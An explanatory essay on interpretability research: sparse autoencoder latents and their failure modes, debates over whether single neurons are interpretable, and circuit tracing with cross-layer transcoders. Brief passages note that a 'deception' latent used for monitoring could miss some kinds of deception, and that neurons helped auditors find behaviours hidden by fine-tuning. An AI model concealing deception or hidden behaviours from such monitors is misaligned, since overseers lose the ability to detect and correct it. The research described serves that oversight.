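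One of the 4,096 latents in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary responded most strongly to text in Arabic script. That suggested a label for the latent, which the team then tested. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 98% where the latent was strongly active and only 25% where it was barely active. The latent also missed some Arabic, including the prefix "al-", which activated a different latent.

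The researchers then tested the latent's effects. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed strength, the continuation changed to match the latent's label. They found no equivalent neuron, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers acknowledge that they picked cases that were easy to check. A computer can recognise Arabic characters, but there is no equally simple test for whether a passage is about fantasy games.

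No one can describe a million latents by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions. McDougall and colleagues give a model passages where the latent is active and others where it isn't, and the model writes a description. They then give a model the description and a shuffled list of passages, and it has to pick out the ones that activate the latent. The description scores higher the more often the model picks correctly.

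An explanation can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well under an earlier method, which mostly rewarded covering the active cases and penalized false alarms only lightly. They expect the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific.

Names based on the strongest examples can also mislead. The best-known latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, is called "Golden Gate Bridge", and nearly all its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the latent's activations are on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that the weaker activations include references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They reply,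 in effect, that strong activations matter most because they influence the output most. That is a fair defence of the name as a description of the latent's effect on the model, but anyone using the latent as a detector also has to deal with the weak activations.

Their most careful example is a latent for errors in code. It was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python. The team tested several narrower and broader readings and found that the latent also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. Steering supported the label, since the model reported an error in correct code when the latent was turned up. When the latent was turned far down and the code was faulty, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

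### From a one-layer model to Claude and GPT-4

In 2023 it was unclear whether feature dictionaries would work on a model in practical use. Within eight months, Templeton and colleagues had trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues followed with GPT-4 in 2024.

| Work | Language model | Where in the model | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
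| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way up | 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Every layer | 16,000 to 1 million |

In the Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But many latents were *dead*, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues cut the share to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining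 error.

Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on models of different sizes, all built like GPT-4, and allowed each dictionary 32 active latents per token. Dictionaries for larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. A researcher who moves to a larger model therefore can't expect a dictionary of the old size to describe it as well.

Most independent work depends on open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released on 19 December 2025, covers five sizes of the open Gemma 3 model. It has SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer, as well as transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to make it. The five Gemma 3 models together have about 44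 billion parameters. Few academic groups could afford to train dictionaries on this scale, so researchers often choose a model that already has them.

### Splitting, absorption and missing concepts

Enlarging a dictionary adds entries, but it can also replace one latent with several more specific ones, which is called *feature splitting*. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one latent covered base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Similarly, in dictionaries trained on Claude, a single San Francisco latent in the smallest became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

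Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a model has an ideal set of very fine features, and that a small dictionary summarises them. If they are right, the exact number of latents matters less, and a coarse dictionary may be a convenient way to start studying a large model. But the researcher still has to decide how fine the features to explain should be. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, and it isn't clear that anyone would want to explain each one separately.

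*Feature absorption* is more troublesome because the latent's name still seems sensible, but the latent fails to activate on some texts where it should. It arises when one concept implies another. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. An SAE with a latent for each should activate both on a text about India. It can activate only one by building the Asia direction into the India latent, and the Asia latent then means "Asia, except India". The same thing happened in the toy dictionary above, where the French latent was at zero on a French word because the "French animal names" latent activated instead.

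In a real dictionary, the exceptions can look arbitrary. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes how a latent for "starts with S" might be active on 95% of the tokens that start with S but inactive on the other 5%. First letters make a good test because the right answer is always known. Researchers train a probe on the model's activations to recognise the letter, then look for words where the probe is right but the letter's own latents are inactive. If another latent supplies the missing signal along the probe's direction, they count the case as absorption.

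*A is for Absorption* (2024) applied this idea to a large set of SAEs, and none had letter latents as accurate as the probes. Very sparse SAEs tended to have letter latents that were reliable when active but missed many words, while latents in less sparse SAEs tended to catch more words but were less reliable when active. Tuning the settings reduced absorption but did not remove it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. Because of absorption, a "deception" latent used for monitoring could work on every example a researcher tries and still fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

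Some concepts that a model knows have no latent in its dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text, and larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Several latents may still represent a missing concept together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City. Failing to find a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

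### Two seeds, two dictionaries

If an SAE uncovered the model's own list of features, training it twice should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise their total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

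SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents per SAE, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. Some unmatched latents were still interpretable, including one with a clear, high-scoring description as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

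The lower stability of the Llama dictionary may reflect its size rather than the size of the language model, because it was four times as large as the Pythia dictionary, and on Pythia alone the overlap fell as dictionaries grew. The older kind of SAE, with a penalty on total strength, was also more stable than TopK. Earlier studies of small dictionaries on GPT-2 had reported over 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

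Two SAEs can reconstruct activations almost equally well even when few of their latents match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with versions trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full version, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, the match rose to 29%.

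The mismatches may be less serious than they appear. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and co-authors, who found that the unstable latents carry little predictive information and cluster in small subspaces that do recur across seeds. Two SAEs may be dividing the same subspace into different latents. If so, the subspace is a better target for interpretation than any single latent within it. McDougall and colleagues include several seeds for some dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2*, so users can check at least some of the latents for stability across seeds.

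### Reconstruction error as lost training compute

An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and whatever it leaves out may matter to the model. The usual test puts x̂ in place of x, lets the rest of the model run, and measures how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. Researchers often report the result as

loss recovered = 1 − (L(SAE) − L(model)) / (L(ablated) − L(model))

where L is the model's prediction loss and "ablated" means that the activations are set to zero. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79%, and their largest 94.5%. They advised taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt", partly because the last few per cent may depend on a very large number of rare features.

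The denominator of loss recovered also makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream in the middle of a deep model leaves a model that barely works. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2, the SAE raises it to 3, and zeroing raises it to 13. Loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or 91%. But a rise of 1 is very large, since on a standard collection of text a rise of just 0.3 is roughly the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters.

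Gao and colleagues asked how much training compute it would take to build a model with the same loss as GPT-4 with a feature dictionary in place. With the 16-million-latent dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on loss recovered.

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq considered that 10% the best result known at the time. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs kept between 1% and 10% of the original compute, or less, and would have been surprised by a score of 50% except on the tiniest models. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, but a circuit made of latents needs SAEs at several layers, and their errors can add up.

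The conversion depends on knowing how a model's loss falls with compute, which is hard to establish, and a dictionary may be useful for a particular job despite a large loss. Perfect reconstruction isn't the goal, since leaving the neurons as they are achieves it but explains nothing. The estimates also predate a method that narrows the gap considerably, a short extra round of training that rewards correct predictions as well as accurate reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues applied it to some of their SAEs. Still, a score in the high nineties isn't reassuring unless the reader knows what baseline was scored as zero.

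### What choosing a latent commits a project to

A latent chosen as a target depends on the SAE's layer, dictionary size, sparsity, amount of training data and seed. Changing any of these can split the latent, make it fail to activate on some examples of its concept, or remove it, even though the language model is the same. The SAE also has reconstruction error, so if the computation of interest lies in what the SAE leaves out, studying the latents will not reveal it.

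An easily labelled latent is only weak evidence that the model uses it, because the SAE may have picked up a pattern in the text. Bricken and colleagues demonstrated this by shuffling the weights of their transformer, which removed what it had learned, and training an SAE on its activations. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single word, such as "file", and would have been easy to label. Most of the others made little sense. The trained model clearly had richer structure, but some easily labelled latents would have appeared even if it had learned nothing.

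Effects on the output are better evidence, because the SAE isn't trained on them. When Templeton and colleagues set a Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent's direction can influence the model, but not that the model relies on the latent in ordinary use. Testing that requires ablating the latent at its natural strength on ordinary prompts.

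Templeton and colleagues studied a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model must complete "John feels". They ablated each active latent in turn and measured how much it shifted the output towards "sad" over "happy". Of the two latents with the largest effects, one represented a wish for time alone and the other represented sadness, which fits a plausible chain of reasoning. The most active latents were less informative. Some only marked the start of the text or the word "be", so a researcher who chose latents by activation strength alone would have studied the wrong ones.

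Before building a project on a latent, it is also worth checking whether the latent appears in a second dictionary trained with another seed, and in one of a different size. If the concept has clear examples, a probe can show where the latent fails to respond. These checks take little work once the dictionaries exist, but they can't show that the latent is a better target than the probe or a handful of neurons. Showing that requires a direct comparison on the same task.

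## Audits of single neurons in modern models

A feature dictionary is only worth the effort if a model's own neurons are too muddled to study directly. The standard view for years has been that they are, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from that view.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view rests on a misreading. Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in current models are understandable and that researchers can interpret them without the dictionary. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, helped create the evidence now in dispute as a co-author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made the neuron for cats and cars a standard example. In 2023 Cammarata also started an OpenAI project that used a language model to explain neurons, but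 it could explain only about 1.7% of them, even by its most generous measure.

### Two famous examples, read again

In 2020 researchers worked out what an image neuron detects partly by synthesising pictures, adjusting the pixels until the neuron was as active as possible. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these pictures whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the synthesis to follow the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked for the images that made the neuron's value most negative.

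The cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to a sharp V shape. Fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The correction is persuasive because the new description covers images that "cats and cars" leaves out and predicts what suppresses the neuron.

The other example was the car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. After tracing and ablating connections, the team concluded that these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. A car seen from the front activates them for the same reason a dog does, and the signal continues to both the car and the dog classes. If the car feature were spread over unrelated neurons, later neurons would have to recover it from that combination. Cammarata found none that do, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

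Losing these examples weakens the case for superposition but doesn't refute it. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network with two neurons and two features could store the features along the two diagonals, at right angles to each other. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the network has as many neurons as features. The mistake about the cat and car examples also doesn't affect the evidence from toy networks that do show superposition.

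### Image networks with more and less room

InceptionV1, the network in both examples, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture for overloading the later layers. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) describes a comparison with ConvNeXt, a more modern image network whose layers add to a running total, as a transformer's do. ConvNeXt had the same training data and a similar number of parameters, but about 99% of the neurons in its last layer had a fairly clear role.

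Cammarata trained versions of the modern network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, one would instead expect unrelated things to share a neuron in small networks, because there are too few neurons to represent each thing separately.

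In a harsher test, researchers cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. That layer has no bypass, so everything had to pass through the ten neurons. They were broader than the original neurons but still coherent. One "curves and loops" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons covered round shapes.

This result is less decisive than it looks. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when they were sparse. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the hypothesis predicts less overlap in an early vision layer than almost anywhere else. Shrinking a layer that stores thousands of rare facts would be a better test.

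By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image network, neurons give less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet lacks the modern improvements that Cammarata credits, so both findings can be true. Whether neurons are a good target for interpretation may depend on the architecture.

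### How one neuron comes to cover "iy" and "do it yourself"

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains this as *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to something adjacent, and then from there to something else. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

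If a network combined concepts merely because they rarely occur together, knowing one of a neuron's concepts would not help a researcher infer the others, but if the concepts grew out of one another, the researcher can follow the links. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that spreads from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, to creatures in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. However, a reader could invent a similar chain for a random list of words. To test the account, a researcher has to check saved copies of the model from during training and see whether the links appeared in the expected order. Cammarata reports having watched neurons grow this way, and says the pattern has held everywhere so far.

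### What "90% of poles" counts

The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Roughly 90% of *neuron poles* had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them:

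activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron is on, while "up" can make its activation positive or negative. With a gate of 3, an "up" of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an "up" of −2 gives about −5.7. With a gate of −3, an "up" of 2 gives only about −0.3. The neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions.

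Judging a neuron's positive and negative poles separately is reasonable, but it raises the score because a neuron that responds to two topics can count as two poles with one topic each. For example, a neuron might be positive on text about Colorado and negative on recipes.

Auditors also have to choose how weak an activation must be before they ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. As a made-up example, suppose it is strongly active on 200 tokens in a million. Auditors who keep everything above half the maximum activation will look at those 200 tokens and find one job. If they keep the top 1% of tokens instead, they will look at 10,000, nearly all with weak activations, and find several loosely related topics. For a neuron that is strongly active on a fifth of all tokens, the 1% rule leaves out most of the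 important activity.

An audit's result also depends on the auditor's tools and categories. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the team's tool missed because it used only the preceding text. An auditor can count a neuron that responds to the same idiom in two languages as having one job or two. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a weaker standard than having one job. Cammarata advises against taking any single score as precise.

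For the same reason, 90% can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023. DeepTech points out that the models, tools and standards all differ. The newer work uses AI agents that form a hypothesis about a neuron, inspect its connections and look for counterexamples, while the older project mostly summarised examples. The improvement could come from better tools, cleaner models or an easier test, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributed.

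Cammarata also reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and says that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly alike. This is the most important claim for frontier models but also the least documented, since the technical companion paper that followed in November studied a model with 35 billion parameters.

### Goodfire's tests on a 35-billion-parameter model

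The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its MLPs consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team tested for three problems that could have made neurons poor targets for interpretation: a neuron might have no identifiable role on its own, respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs, or be too hard to describe precisely enough to predict when it is active.

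The sparsity test measures how many neurons matter on a given token. In each layer, the researchers kept the most strongly active neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. If the intact model had a loss of 2, the rise would be 0.058, about a fifth of the gap in loss between the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. That is a small rise for removing so many neurons, but it is an average over text and could hide a large rise on something rare.

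Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output. They call each such pattern a *subcircuit* and group similar subcircuits into *modes*, the neuron's distinct roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by subcircuit is better than grouping by whether the texts look alike to a reader, because topics that seem unrelated may serve the same computation. But the number of modes depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one mode. The team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

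The last tests check the written descriptions. An agent studies a neuron and describes it, and a second model works from the description alone.

- In the detection test, the second model judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage and was right 95% of the time, with random text as the alternative.
- In the simulation test, it guessed the neuron's value token by token. The researchers ablated the neuron and put the guesses in its place, which undid 73% of the damage that the test could undo at best. This covered only the range where the neuron is strongly active.
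- In the synthesis test, it wrote new text to activate the neuron. Some of this text produced higher activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these, since even "something about Colorado" would separate most relevant passages from random ones. Cammarata's essay reports a stricter test, in which agents took 200 randomly chosen neurons and wrote passages that should activate each one, along with others that were close in meaning but shouldn't. Where the team could evaluate the description properly, 76% of the passages meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses. The descriptions therefore capture much more than a broad topic, although about a quarter of their positive predictions fail.

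In all three sets of tests, the results are strongest where neurons are most active. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports ignoring weak activations when explaining ordinary predictions, but someone using a neuron to detect a rare behaviour would still need to know what its weak activations mean.

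### Neurons judged by what they write

A neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still have the same effect on the model's output in each. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the probability of "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John".

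Shone and Dunlap, who published this work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, therefore used a tool called the *J-lens* to read the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream. Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that the tool is built by nudging the stream at one layer, recording how the final layer changes, and averaging over many prompts. The result shows which words a vector at that layer makes more or less likely.

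By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread across neurons, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow what the model was doing.

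The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. An audit of the texts that activate the John neuron might find two roles, while an audit of its output finds one. The output is more useful for predicting what the model will write, but it isn't enough to tell whether the model is thinking about scripture or software. The J-lens also describes a neuron in words, which suits neurons that promote particular words better than those that pass an intermediate result to a later layer.

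*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a second post by the same researchers, uses single neurons for practical tasks without training anything or labelling examples. An agent or a similarity search picked neurons by what activates them and what they output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. These results make single neurons an easy first thing to try, especially when there are no labelled examples.

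### Twenty-three models and a fixed loss budget

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model, so their result doesn't show how sparsity changes with size. They fixed the number of neurons and measured the loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reversed this test and applied it to 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needs on each token to stay within that limit.

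In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Larger models therefore look sparser. But they also have many more neurons, as dividing the number needed by the share shows:

smallest: 14,000 / 0.379 ≈ 37,000 neurons in total

largest: 286,000 / 0.215 ≈ 1.33 million neurons in total

The largest model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, but the share it needs on each token is only 0.57 times as large, so it needs about 20 times as many neurons per token. The other three families of dense models (those that use their whole MLP on every token) follow the same pattern.

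| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model in every family, which is mildly encouraging. Still, a full account of one prediction in the largest Gemma would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, however clear each one is. Part of the increase may come from setting the budget at 2.9% of the loss. Larger models have a lower loss, so the same percentage is a smaller absolute amount and a slightly stricter limit.

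inneratom-ai also found that the original result depends on what one counts. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Goodfire's model has a *shared expert* that works on every token, and the 92.2% test left it alone. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When the study ranked all of the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the budget.

Neurons inside an expert look selective partly because they receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the researchers replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Sorting the tokens may therefore account for much of the apparent selectivity in those models. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the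 token's identity.

The study undercuts the use of a small percentage as evidence that a large model will be easy to explain. Despite its title, it doesn't contradict the claim that most poles have one function, because a model could need a million perfectly clear neurons on every token or a hundred incomprehensible ones.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both camps could be partly right. Linsefors believes that a typical well-trained transformer without capacity to spare compresses extra features into the residual stream, but not into its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more, because it carries every layer's output and has fewer dimensions than a typical MLP has neurons. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and Linsefors doubts that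 correcting the errors would be worth the resources the network would need to do it. Some evidence also comes from VPD, a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into simpler components, which found fewer working components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas superposition there would suggest more.

If Linsefors is right, the best unit to interpret depends on the part of the model. The large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were trained on the residual stream, so clear MLP neurons wouldn't make them redundant. Cammarata also found, 雷峰网 reports, that SAE features responded several times as broadly as the original neurons. That wouldn't make the dictionaries redundant either. How broadly a feature responds depends heavily on the size of its dictionary, so the comparison needs dictionaries of several sizes before it counts as evidence against SAEs.

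Compression in the stream would also be a problem for anyone tracing circuits between clear neurons. Turner and colleagues point out that even perfectly interpretable parts have to pass information through the narrow stream, where their signals overlap. The weights can then indicate a strong link between two parts that are never active together. Turner and colleagues call such weights *interference weights*. A researcher who reads connections from the weights alone could find links that the model never uses, and would have to check which parts are active together on real text to avoid this.

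### What would settle it

All these percentages also depend on the text the researchers sampled. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people want interpretability for unexpected behaviour in new situations, and that an explanation should reveal more than reading the prompt would. testingthewaters reasonably asks for tests on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass safety training. Shone and Dunlap write that researchers gave up on neurons partly because of a 2021 finding that a neuron's explanation can change with the dataset.

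Other researchers cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) doubt that much has changed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the work interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside top models. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

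Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may both be defensible, because it is possible to know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they produce an answer together. Whether most neurons have one job is a narrower question and easier to resolve. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim. To be convincing, such a study would have to fix its activation threshold and its definition of "one job" in advance, and draw neurons at random from models of several sizes. The same judges should also label SAE latents and random directions without knowing which is which. If random directions scored nearly as well as neurons, the judges would be too generous. If latents scored no better than neurons, the SAE would have added little that a label can capture.

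Testing whether combinations of neurons represent a concept requires a different experiment. Researchers could take a concept that a probe detects reliably, such as whether a statement is false, and look for individual neurons that represent it. If they find none, but a direction across many neurons predicts the concept and intervening on that direction changes the output, then single neurons are the wrong target for that concept, even if they have clear labels.

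## Circuit tracing in large models

Researchers found the IOI circuit by hand among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Large models have far more heads, and each can take part in many unrelated tasks, so a circuit made of whole heads is often too coarse to explain much. Many researchers now build circuits from the latents of sparse dictionaries instead.

SAE latents are hard to connect into a circuit. An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, and an MLP sits between one SAE and the next. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the effect of one latent on a later one depends on what else is active. A *transcoder* avoids this problem by computing its latents from the MLP's input and using them to approximate the MLP's output. The connection from one latent to the next is then linear, as long as attention stays fixed.

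*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which show which latents influenced each other and the output on a single prompt. The team applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), which imitates all of a model's MLPs together. Each latent gets its input from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one:

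a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix for that layer, and a(ℓ) is the vector of its latents' strengths. D(k→ℓ) is the decoder matrix through which the latents of layer k contribute to layer ℓ. ŷ(ℓ) approximates the real MLP output y(ℓ). Training is much like training an SAE, with the reconstruction error summed over all layers.

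The extra decoders in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shorten the paths through the graph. With a separate transcoder for each layer, similar latents often activate one another in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path had seven steps, all of them Copenhagen latents, and the CLT replaced them with latents in the first layer. Overall, the CLT cut the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

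A shorter path isn't always more accurate. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, so it is inaccurate if the original model really works that way.

### From the model to the graph

A *replacement model* uses the CLT's output in place of every MLP's output and keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the largest CLT had 10 million latents, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens couldn't raise the score.

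The CLT for Haiku, a model that people used, had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model's CLT, even though it had three times as many latents.

Errors of this size would spoil a trace, so the team corrects the replacement model separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's approximation. Each correction appears in the graph as an *error node*, which influences later nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation. The researchers also freeze the *attention patterns* (how much attention each head gives to each token) and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values in the original model.

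The corrected version, called the *local replacement model*, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

With attention frozen, the influence of one latent s on a later latent t is

edge(s→t) = strength of s × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its value before JumpReLU applies the threshold. The graph's other nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the most likely outputs.

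Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and the next step is to prune them. The team takes the absolute size of each edge and divides it by the total going into the same node. This gives a matrix N of direct influences. N² then contains the influences that take two steps, N³ those that take three, and the total is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The rows of B for the output tokens show how much each node matters to the answer, and the researchers remove the nodes that matter least. This typically removes nine nodes in ten, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%.

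The researchers then label the remaining latents and group similar ones into *supernodes*. On a prompt about an acronym, for example, three latents responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's initial D mattered. Grouping takes judgement, which none of the automatic methods the team tried could replace.

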